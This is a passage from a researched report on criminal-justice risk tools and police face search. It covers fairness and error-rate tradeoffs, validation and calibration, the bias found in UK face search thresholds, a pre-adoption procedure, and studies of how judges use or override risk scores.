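| False positive rate | 135 of 350 = 39% | 45 of 450 = 10% |

The tool catches 60 per cent of future rearrests in each group, and its flags are equally reliable. But group 1 has three times as many rearrests to catch, so it gets three times as many flags and three times as many wrong ones. Those wrong flags also fall on a smaller number of people, because fewer members of group 1 would avoid rearrest. Chouldechova's formula covers every such case:

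FPR = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and *p* is the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their FPRs must differ too. The main exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong.

A developer could equalise the error rates instead. If the tool still flagged 60 per cent of the people who were later rearrested in each group, but had a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both, 56 per cent of those flagged in group 1 would be rearrested, compared with 25 per cent in group 2. A judge would see the same label on defendants from the two groups even though their risks of rearrest were very different.

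Chouldechova advises looking at what happens to people who are flagged, because a high score can lead to a harsher penalty in one system and to extra support in another. Where a high score can lead to detention, the false positive rate deserves the most attention. Equal false positive rates aren't enough, however, since a developer could achieve them by wrongly flagging more people in the group with the lower rate, which would help nobody. The base rates also need checking, because if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

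### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Critics say fairness rules make tools less accurate and harm the public because more dangerous people go free. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains the theory behind this tradeoff. If the most accurate tool makes more mistakes about one group, and nobody can improve its predictions for that group, the only way to equalise the mistakes is to make the tool less accurate for the other group. In practice, researchers have sometimes improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

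On the COMPAS data, developers can make a model fairer with very little loss of accuracy. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports a method that reduced the gap in error rates between groups from 24 to 13 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 68.1 to 67.8 per cent. Two other methods in the same comparison lost eight or nine points of accuracy and still left gaps of about 20 points, so a bad result with one method does not show that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

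Cofone and Khern-am-nuai question whether lower accuracy is a drawback. Accuracy here means success in predicting rearrest, and they argue that if arrests are racially biased, a tool that predicts them less well may reflect actual crime better. They also found that an ordinary model can make the bias worse. In the COMPAS data, Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. When the researchers trained a standard model on those data, the figure rose to about 2.7.

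Their published counts also show that two models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. Among 1,244 people, an unadjusted model wrongly flagged 141 and missed 151 who reoffended. (The article calls the missed cases false positives, which reverses the usual meaning.) When the researchers adjusted the model towards equal error rates, it wrongly flagged only 39 people but missed 261. Accuracy fell only from 76.5 to 75.9 per cent, because the drop in wrong flags nearly offset the rise in missed cases. Wrong flags fell sharply in both racial groups, so the adjustment worked largely like a move from threshold A to threshold B.

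A different rule, which required the model to rate equal shares of each group as low risk, reduced the number of people flagged from 300 to 23. This is hard to see as a correction for racially biased arrests, since flags for people who were not Black also fell, from 82 to 9. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. They make a good case that less accurate predictions of rearrest do not prove a loss of safety, but they cannot show that the adjusted models predict crime better, because nobody has data on all crimes.

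Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a compromise in which the developer gives each kind of error a weight and minimises the weighted total, while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small margin of each other. This can be more accurate than requiring exact equality. It also requires somebody to state the weights, which is the same decision as choosing between A and B.

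### Words and colours

The Gangs Matrix showed officers a red, amber or green rating for each person, and HART used high, moderate and low. These labels are quick to read, but they don't show how often the tool is wrong. At threshold A, 60 per cent of the people the tool labels "high risk" would not be rearrested. A screen could instead say that about 4 in 10 people with this label were rearrested within two years. HART's documentation described its output as a forecast of "offender dangerousness", although the people it scored had been arrested but not convicted. Yeung and Harkens want the screen to show what a score means, its limits, and a reminder that the person can ask for reasons and contest the decision.

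### Who decides, and what they write down

Yeung and Harkens argue that developers build justice tools without regard to the public law duties of the officials who will use them. They attribute this to "contextual detachment". As they describe it, a computer scientist defines the inputs and outputs of a problem and ignores everything else, including where the data came from and what will happen to the person being assessed. A wrong guess about who wants toothpaste does little harm in advertising, but decisions in criminal justice are "rights-critical" because a mistake can violate someone's legal rights. Developers rarely document the choices they make when building a tool, and nobody can work them all out later by inspecting it.

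Yeung and Harkens draw their evidence from three tools, the Gangs Matrix, HART and SyRI, and mostly from public documents, so they can't show how common the habit is. HART doesn't fit the description perfectly, because its designers considered the consequences of each kind of error and a senior police official took part. But the designers' account didn't discuss the presumption of innocence, which a lawyer on the team would probably have raised. Yeung and Harkens therefore want lawyers to work with developers throughout, and want agencies to abandon any tool they cannot show to be lawful.

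They also propose a public register listing each tool's legal authority, its data, how it balances the two kinds of error, and who chose that balance. The table below extends the idea to all six choices and suggests who should be responsible for each.

| Choice | Who usually decides | Who should decide | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Developer, from the data available | Agency, with legal advice | The exact event and period predicted, and why they fit the legal question |
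| Records | Developer and the agency's data staff | Agency, with data protection advice | Sources, dates, known gaps, and how people got into the data |
| Factors | Developer | Agency, after hearing from defence lawyers and affected groups | Factors used and rejected, with reasons |
| Threshold | Developer, sometimes with the agency | Legislature, or a court or public body it authorises | Both kinds of error at several thresholds, and the weight given to each |
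| Fairness measure | Developer | The body that sets the threshold | Results for each group on every main measure |
| Words and colours | Interface designer | Agency, after trying them out on staff | The wording, and the rearrest rate behind each label |

Developers can reply that their choices are easier to challenge than those of an unaided judge, whose threshold for detention is unspoken. The Harris County researchers had to model magistrates' past rulings to infer even roughly how they were deciding. Anyone can read a written threshold, argue that it is wrong and have it changed for every later defendant. HART's designers openly called their weighting of errors a value judgment, which is why Yeung and Harkens could criticise it in such detail.

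This is a strong reply, but it works only if developers publish their choices. Yeung and Harkens studied three tools and could find public information about how the designers had weighed the errors only for HART. Much of it came from the master's thesis that Urwin had put online.

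## Validation and the decision to adopt

Even if a developer publishes every design choice, an agency thinking of buying the tool still has to find out how well it works on the people the agency deals with. Researchers test this with a validation study, in which they score a group of people, or run the tool on old case files, and then check what happened to each person over a fixed period, such as two years. The study should use cases that the developers didn't use to build the tool, since most tools look good on the data they were built from.

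### How to read a validation study

Most studies first report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how often a tool ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender. Suppose three people who reoffend score 8, 6 and 3, and four people who don't reoffend score 7, 4, 2 and 1. That makes 12 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in 9 of them, so the AUC is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

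The six pretrial tools mentioned earlier had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Another review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for nine sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widened the range to between 0.42 (worse than guessing) and 0.82, so an agency shouldn't put much trust in a high figure from a small sample. An older analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

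These tools rank people better than chance, but a tool with an AUC of 0.64 still ranks more than a third of the pairs wrong. The AUC also summarizes performance across every possible threshold, which helps researchers compare tools. But a court uses one threshold, and two tools with the same AUC can make quite different mistakes there. A buyer therefore needs each group's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the agency will use, along with the number of people in each group.

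Calibration is a separate test of whether the tool's percentages are right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people it rates at 10 per cent will reoffend. A tool can rank people fairly well and still fail this test, as in the invented example below. A developer built a tool in county A and sold it to county B. Each county has 1,000 people in each band.

| Tool's estimate | Rearrested in county A | Rearrested in county B |
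|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 150 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Both AUCs fall within the published range for pretrial tools, so a buyer who looked only at the AUC would see little wrong. But every estimate in county B is twice what it should be, so a judge who reads "50 per cent" is looking at someone with a one in four chance of rearrest. Differences in policing, local services or how quickly courts hear cases could cause a gap like this. County B could correct the estimates with its own figures, but only after testing the tool locally. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

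### Missing outcomes for people in jail

Researchers can see whether someone reoffends only if a court released that person. They call this the selective labels problem because judges' decisions select whose outcomes are known.

Suppose a tool gives each of 200 defendants a 40 per cent chance of rearrest. The judge learns at the hearing that 100 of them have steady work and a family to support, and their real chance is 20 per cent. The other 100 have neither, and their real chance is 60 per cent. The tool's figure is right for the 200 as a whole. If the judge releases the first 100 and detains the rest, a researcher checking the tool sees a rearrest rate of 20 per cent and concludes that the tool's estimate is twice the true risk. If the judge had instead detained 100 people for irrelevant reasons, such as their manner in court, the released group would have been typical of the 200 and the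 researcher would have seen a rate of about 40 per cent. To interpret the result, the researcher has to know why the judge detained people, and court records rarely show that.

The problem gets worse after a court adopts the tool. If judges detain nearly everyone labeled "high risk," almost nobody with that label has a chance to show that it was wrong, and the data on those detained can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

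Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would have detained, and researchers can use what those people do afterwards to estimate what the defendants detained by strict judges might have done. This doesn't help with defendants whom every judge would detain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that validation studies often pay too little attention to how courts and police produced the outcomes in their data, so the AUC figures above deserve some caution.

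### The face search on the Police National Database

Testers of face search software can avoid selective labels by photographing volunteers, because the testers then know the right answer to every search. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this with the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results. The police gained the search function in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, but the government did not commission this independent test until the winter of 2023.

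The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested software by searching about 180,000 real custody images for the faces of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The database held another picture of the same person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is missing from the database.

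The table shows how often the software found the right person, and how often it returned a wrong face when the right one was missing. The groups refer to the person in the submitted photograph.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right person found** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
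| White | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| **Wrong face returned** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
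| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong face about 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That ratio is unreliable because it depends on a tiny number of errors for white women, and it falls to about 5 at 0.70. The gap in percentage points grows from about 10 at 0.80 to 57 at 0.70, and it is a better guide to how many people the software wrongly puts forward.

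The strictest setting, 0.90, also produced a disparity, as the software missed 13 per cent of Black people who were in the database but only 2 per cent of Asian people. The 0.85 setting looks like a good compromise. The Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in wrong results at that setting, but the test included only 60 Black women, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

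A wrong result puts the people whose photographs are in the database at risk, because the police may start to treat them as suspects. They usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police search for. The Laboratory estimated the results at 0.70 if the people in the submitted pictures had the same demographic mix as people arrested nationally. Black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong faces at the top of the list, though they account for about 1 per cent of arrests, while white men would make up 29 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent of arrests.

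Real searches are harder than the test. The test photographs were mostly clear, while police often search with stills from security cameras and doorbells. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

#### What the police knew and did

The public learned of these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to describe what happened in between. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. When the Laboratory's findings reached the National Police Chiefs' Council in 2024, it ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then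 complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent, which at 25,000 searches a month would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The forces were reasonably concerned that some of the lost matches may have identified offenders, but the figures don't show how many did. In the Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8 percentage points of correct matches. If the results were similar for police pictures, nearly all the lost "leads" would have been searches that returned only the wrong people. If blurred pictures produce lower scores, as is likely, the police lost correct matches as well. They could have checked by rerunning, at both thresholds, old searches in which they later confirmed who the suspect was.

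The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. In the Laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. At those thresholds, the share of searches that return wrong results ranges from 2.7 per cent to a third or more. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers if the police threshold is much below 0.80.

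The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did, even though it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it earlier.

#### The part nobody tested

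The Home Office mainly responds that a trained operator and then an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before they act. The police reissued their training and guidance after the findings. But the Laboratory tested only the software, and whether operators can correct the bias was outside the scope of its report. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

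Even a good check could leave the disparity in place. On the Laboratory's figures, if the software ran 1,000 searches for Black women and 1,000 for white men at a threshold of 0.75, and none of them were in the database, it would return a wrong face for 385 of the Black women and 16 of the white men. If operators caught 95 per cent of the errors in both groups, they would still wrongly confirm about 19 matches for Black women and about one for white men. The check would remove most of the errors, but the ratio between the groups would stay at 24 to 1. To close the gap, operators would have to be far better at rejecting wrong matches for Black women than for white men, and there is no published evidence that they are.

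Testing the whole process would mean mixing searches with known answers into operators' normal work and counting the errors that remain at the end. For a risk score, a court could show judges the score in a random half of cases and compare decisions and later outcomes with those in the other half. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the effect of showing judges the score as a separate question from whether the tool predicts well and from whether it predicts better than a judge. An accurate score has no effect if judges ignore it, and a tool that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

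#### A new algorithm with the same kind of threshold

The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and the vendor said that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups. That is encouraging, but a fair setting protects people only if the police use it, and forces have already rejected a stricter setting on the old software. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, on an earlier Laboratory test for two other forces, also reported settings without significant differences in their live system. But the test found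 an imbalance between groups at lower thresholds, as Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* noted. The Home Office plans to monitor the new service, but says policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which leaves the police free to lower the threshold again.

Essex Police was more cautious with its live facial recognition cameras in public places. It paused them after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In November 2026, the government announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

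### A procedure for deciding before launch

In the British case, police forces already depended on the tool when the independent results arrived, and a safer setting felt like a loss to them. The Council on Criminal Justice's March 2026 framework sets out how an agency could make these decisions earlier. Suppose the county that will hear Sam Carter's case is considering buying a pretrial risk tool.

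The county first has to define the problem in measurable terms, such as "one defendant in five misses a court date". It then explains how the tool would reduce that number, how much improvement would justify the cost, and why something simpler wouldn't work as well. Text message reminders, for example, might do more for less money. The county also assesses whether it has the data, staff and legal advice to run the tool.

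An assessment team of managers, lawyers and future users then screens the tool for prohibited uses. As well as decisions about liberty without substantial human review, the list covers tools that:

- impair someone's right to contest or appeal a decision
- get around constitutional or other legal protections
- track, or discourage, groups engaged in lawful activities such as protest
- select people by race, religion or another protected characteristic, with unjustified discriminatory effects
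- systematically undermine human dignity.

The county can proceed with a tool in any of these categories only if it documents that it has removed the feature or fully dealt with the risk.

The team then rates the tool's risk and its opportunity, meaning its likely benefit, as low or substantial. Any tool that influences detention is likely to count as substantial risk. The "substantial" category is deliberately wide and might start at 4 on a ten-point scale. The team must base its estimate of the benefit on evidence rather than the vendor's promises, and compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same money. Savings for the agency count for less if defendants are harmed by the tool's errors.

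| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Proceed carefully, with all the extra safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Standard deployment | Study costs and benefits first |

A pretrial tool could easily fall into the "generally avoid" category. A good AUC shows that the tool can rank defendants by risk, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at most modest effects on judges' decisions, so the county would need better evidence that the tool improves those decisions.

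If the county goes ahead, the agency head approves the classification before procurement begins. The contract should set enforceable performance and fairness standards, give the county rights over its data, allow audits and let the county terminate the agreement. For complex systems, it should also require the vendor to supply updates for the life of the contract, a term that might have helped the British police. If the vendor refuses essential terms, the county should look for another vendor or reconsider using AI.

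The county next pilots the tool in its own courts against success criteria that officials set beforehand. Officials compare the results with existing practice, check for differences between groups and formally decide whether to continue. Because a pretrial tool carries substantial risk, experts with no ties to the vendor or the county should also validate it and publish their results, and the agency head has to approve the launch in writing.

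The pilot is the best opportunity to test the tool together with the judges who will use it, but only if the county designs it to do that. A pilot that records only how well the scores predicted missed court dates would repeat the validation study in a new place. The scholar Ben Green would go further and require agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt a tool.

#### Who can say no

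| Step | What should stop the project | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and readiness | No clear problem, no reason to prefer AI, or serious gaps in capacity with no plan to fill them | Agency head |
| Prohibited uses | A prohibited feature that nobody can fix | Assessment team, with legal advice |
| Classification | High risk and low benefit, unless the agency justifies going ahead in writing | Agency head |
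| Contract | The vendor refuses essential terms | Procurement and legal officials |
| Pilot | Constitutional violations, or harm that nobody can mitigate | Agency head |

The agency head, who may have wanted the tool, makes most of these decisions. Lawyers can recommend rejection, and technical staff can recommend ending a project. Defence lawyers and community representatives can raise concerns and propose changes, but they have no veto. A chief who wanted more leads could still approve a lower threshold, as British police chiefs did. But under this process, the chief would have to sign for the decision, and outsiders could compare it with published test results.

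The order of the steps is also awkward, because the county signs a contract before the pilot produces the local evidence the county most needs. By the time the results arrive, it has spent money and trained staff. The right to end the contract cheaply after a failed pilot is therefore one of its most important terms.

The Council admits that it doesn't know what minimum staff and expertise an agency needs before it adopts AI, or how small agencies can get independent technical and legal advice. It suggests regional review bodies, shared services and lists of approved vendors, but doesn't settle who would pay for them or run them. This is a serious gap, because a small sheriff's office could fill in every form and still have nobody who can tell whether a tool is well calibrated. Shared testing would help with the technical work, but each county would still need its own outcome data to check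 the calibration.

The procedure can also miss tools that nobody formally buys. Staff may start using a general chatbot for case work without a purchase to trigger a review, and the provider may change the model at any time. The Council wants every agency to have a policy on this use.

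## Judges, prison staff and police using risk scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, is one of the few places to have tested a risk tool together with the officials who use it. From 2017 to 2019, the county supplied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of its bail hearings and withheld it in the rest. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) also sat in on hearings and interviewed staff, so their interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describes in detail how officials review a risk score in practice.

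### A bail hearing, step by step

Suppose the police in Dane County arrest Sam Carter. On the morning of his hearing, two court employees called assessors find his name on a list from the jail. They search state court records, an FBI database and public records from other places for his convictions and missed court dates, and enter what they find into a program. The program calculates his PSA scores and adds a recommendation on bail and supervision, using a table that the county adopted. The assessors complete 15 to 30 of these reports a day.

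The hearing takes place that afternoon in a courtroom attached to the jail. A commissioner presides, and Carter attends in person with a public defender. The defender and the prosecutor usually get the printout only minutes before the session starts. The commissioner reads the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the incident and the printout, then listens to both lawyers. The defender may mention Carter's job or family, which an assistant asked him about that morning.

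The commissioner then chooses between a signature bond, which lets Carter leave on a promise to return, and cash bail, which Carter must pay before leaving. The commissioner usually mentions the PSA when announcing the decision, and an assessor in the courtroom brings it up if he forgets. Each case takes three to seven minutes, and the commissioner sees 20 to 40 people in an afternoon.

The commissioner can accept, change or ignore the recommendation. Overriding was almost as easy in Kentucky, where *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. An officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The judge only had to give a reason to override the recommendation, and "flight risk" was enough.

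*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a more hurried process in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there usually decide from a written report before the hearing, then announce the result by video in under five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attends, and the judge rarely asks the defendant anything. If Carter had an innocent explanation for a missed court date, he could probably give it only after the judge had decided.

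### What the Dane County trial found

Court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible case but printed it only when the case number was even. Clerks numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not choose a defendant's group. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the data to count how often the decision matched the recommendation.

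| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Advice was cash bail, decision was a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Advice was a signature bond, decision was cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the advice followed it 70 per cent of the time. In these counts, however, 70 per cent is how often the commissioner's decisions matched the tool's advice when he had not seen it. When he had seen it, agreement was less than six percentage points higher. Most of the apparent compliance was therefore coincidence, because the commissioner and the tool used similar facts and often reached the same answer. The number of signature bonds was 705 both in the cases where he saw the advice and in those where he did not.

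Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the advice made the decisions more accurate. They counted cash bail as correct if the person would have missed court or offended after a signature bond, and a signature bond as correct if the person would have done neither. The random split lets them compare the groups even though nobody can observe what the people who got cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 people in each group would miss court if they got a signature bond. If 180 people with signature bonds miss court in one group, the commissioner must have set cash bail for the other 70. If only 170 do so in the other group, he must have set it for 80. The difference is 10 whatever the total is, so the researchers don't need to know the total.

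By this measure, seeing the tool's advice made no significant difference to the commissioner's error rate. Following the recommendation every time would have increased errors. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25 per cent, and many of the additional people required to pay would have behaved well without it. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool alone made significantly more errors than the commissioner, whether or not the commissioner had seen its advice.

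#### One commissioner

Greiner and colleagues report that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings in the trial, which covered 1,891 cases. The trial is therefore good evidence of how he responded to the PSA, but it can't show how much other officials' responses would differ.

Hanson also told the researchers that he read the printout by starting with the score for missing court and the record of missed dates behind it. He then checked whether the person already had a case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid little attention to the violence warning and even less to the recommendation, which he doubted was based on evidence. The agreement rate therefore measures his response to a part of the printout that he partly discounted. He may have used the tool mainly as a quick way to look up someone's record.

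As he got used to the tool, Hanson found he could partly guess the scores he was not shown. If he guessed well, the two groups became more alike and the trial understated the tool's influence. He was also sure the tool improved his decisions, and told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover cases from the whole 30 months and two years of follow-up. They show no significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. New crime occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it.

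Seeing the PSA did change some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the commissioner could see the PSA. Most of that shift was to cash bail of $500 or less. Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons why this made no difference to outcomes. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. If the second reason is right, better review and a better tool could have prevented very little, even if both were perfect.

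Before these findings were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

### Whose overrides help

Angelova and colleagues could compare 62 judges without running an experiment because the mid-Atlantic city they studied assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The local tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime from 1 to 6, and recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime. Judges departed from the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

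The researchers evaluated these overrides by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who detains nearly everyone will see little misconduct, however badly they choose whom to release. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared the misconduct among those 80 with the misconduct they estimated would have occurred if the tool had released the 80 with the lowest scores. They estimated what detained defendants would have done from the outcomes of people whom more lenient judges had released.

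On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random, and 90 per cent did worse than the tool. The other 10 per cent beat it, and the researchers found that these judges improved fairness as well as accuracy.

The better judges overrode the tool at similar rates to the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they handled facts that the tool did not use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a victim. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they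 rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

The groups had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. With 62 judges, the top tenth is about six people, so any description of them is tentative. The finding about the other 90 per cent is more reliable because it holds under several definitions of misconduct and ways of estimating it.

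This appears to contradict the Dane County result, where the commissioner beat the tool, but the two studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the county had set them, with a threshold that led the tool to recommend cash bail for many people who did not need it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so a harsh threshold could not count against the tool. Their city had also built and updated its tool using data on local defendants, and its judges decided without hearing from lawyers, whereas Hanson heard from both sides. Any of these differences could help the tool relative to the judge, and neither study can separate their effects.

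### What an algorithm might achieve alone

The best-known argument for trusting the algorithm comes from a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. It used bail cases from New York City, where judges could legally consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a machine learning model to predict misconduct and estimated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was released. Crime, which here mainly means missing court, could have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could have fallen by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. The model could have achieved these results while also reducing racial disparities.

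The judges struggled most with risky defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. Stricter judges drew their extra detentions from across the range of risk rather than from the next riskiest people. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, reduced crime more than the judges did, which suggests that part of the problem was inconsistency. Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates in Texas also differed widely in how they treated similar cases.

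These gains assume that the algorithm replaces the judge, which no court in the studies described here has done. The estimates also depend on assumptions about what people in jail would have done if released, although the researchers tested several. Rambachan re-examined the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes, and that replacing those decisions was a clear improvement, but that replacing every decision was an improvement only under some views of how to weigh crime against detention.

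A court that used the model only to advise judges would probably gain less, because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city lost part of their tool's benefit by overriding it, even though it predicted better than they did.

### When a recommendation changes the decision

A change in Kentucky law in June 2011 makes it possible to test whether judges respond to a risk score itself or to a recommendation about how to use it. Judges could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law recommended that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant.

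The recommendation still changed judges' decisions. After the law took effect, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the high-risk group, for whom the law made no recommendation. Part of that increase may have come from judges who had ignored the scores before, because the law also required officers to mention them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80 per cent of cases and, after adjusting for the cases where they had not, attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation alone, among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation mattered even for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk. Their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

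Albright explains the results by judges' desire to avoid blame. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose a similar theory in which a recommendation becomes the default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker. Albright doesn't observe judges' motives, but the results fit this account better than the idea that judges were simply learning about risk.

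A 2018 study of the same Kentucky law by the economist Megan Stevenson found a less dramatic effect. Bail decisions changed significantly, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and judges drifted back towards their old habits. Both findings can be true because Albright measured what judges ordered in the first two years, while Stevenson also looked at who got out of jail and what happened later. An earlier paper by Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A seemingly neutral rule can therefore produce unequal results if officials make more exceptions for one group.

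In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice and that, here too, the tool's influence declined over time. Age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient departures, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the tool recommended. The study's tentative simulation suggests that if judges had followed the tool consistently, there would have been less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending.

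Not all of these departures are mistakes. A sentencing judge also has to consider punishment and the seriousness of the crime, and may think a young defendant deserves less blame even if young people reoffend more. These considerations make overrides harder to evaluate at sentencing than at a bail hearing, but they do not explain why race should matter.

### Near-automatic acceptance in Spain

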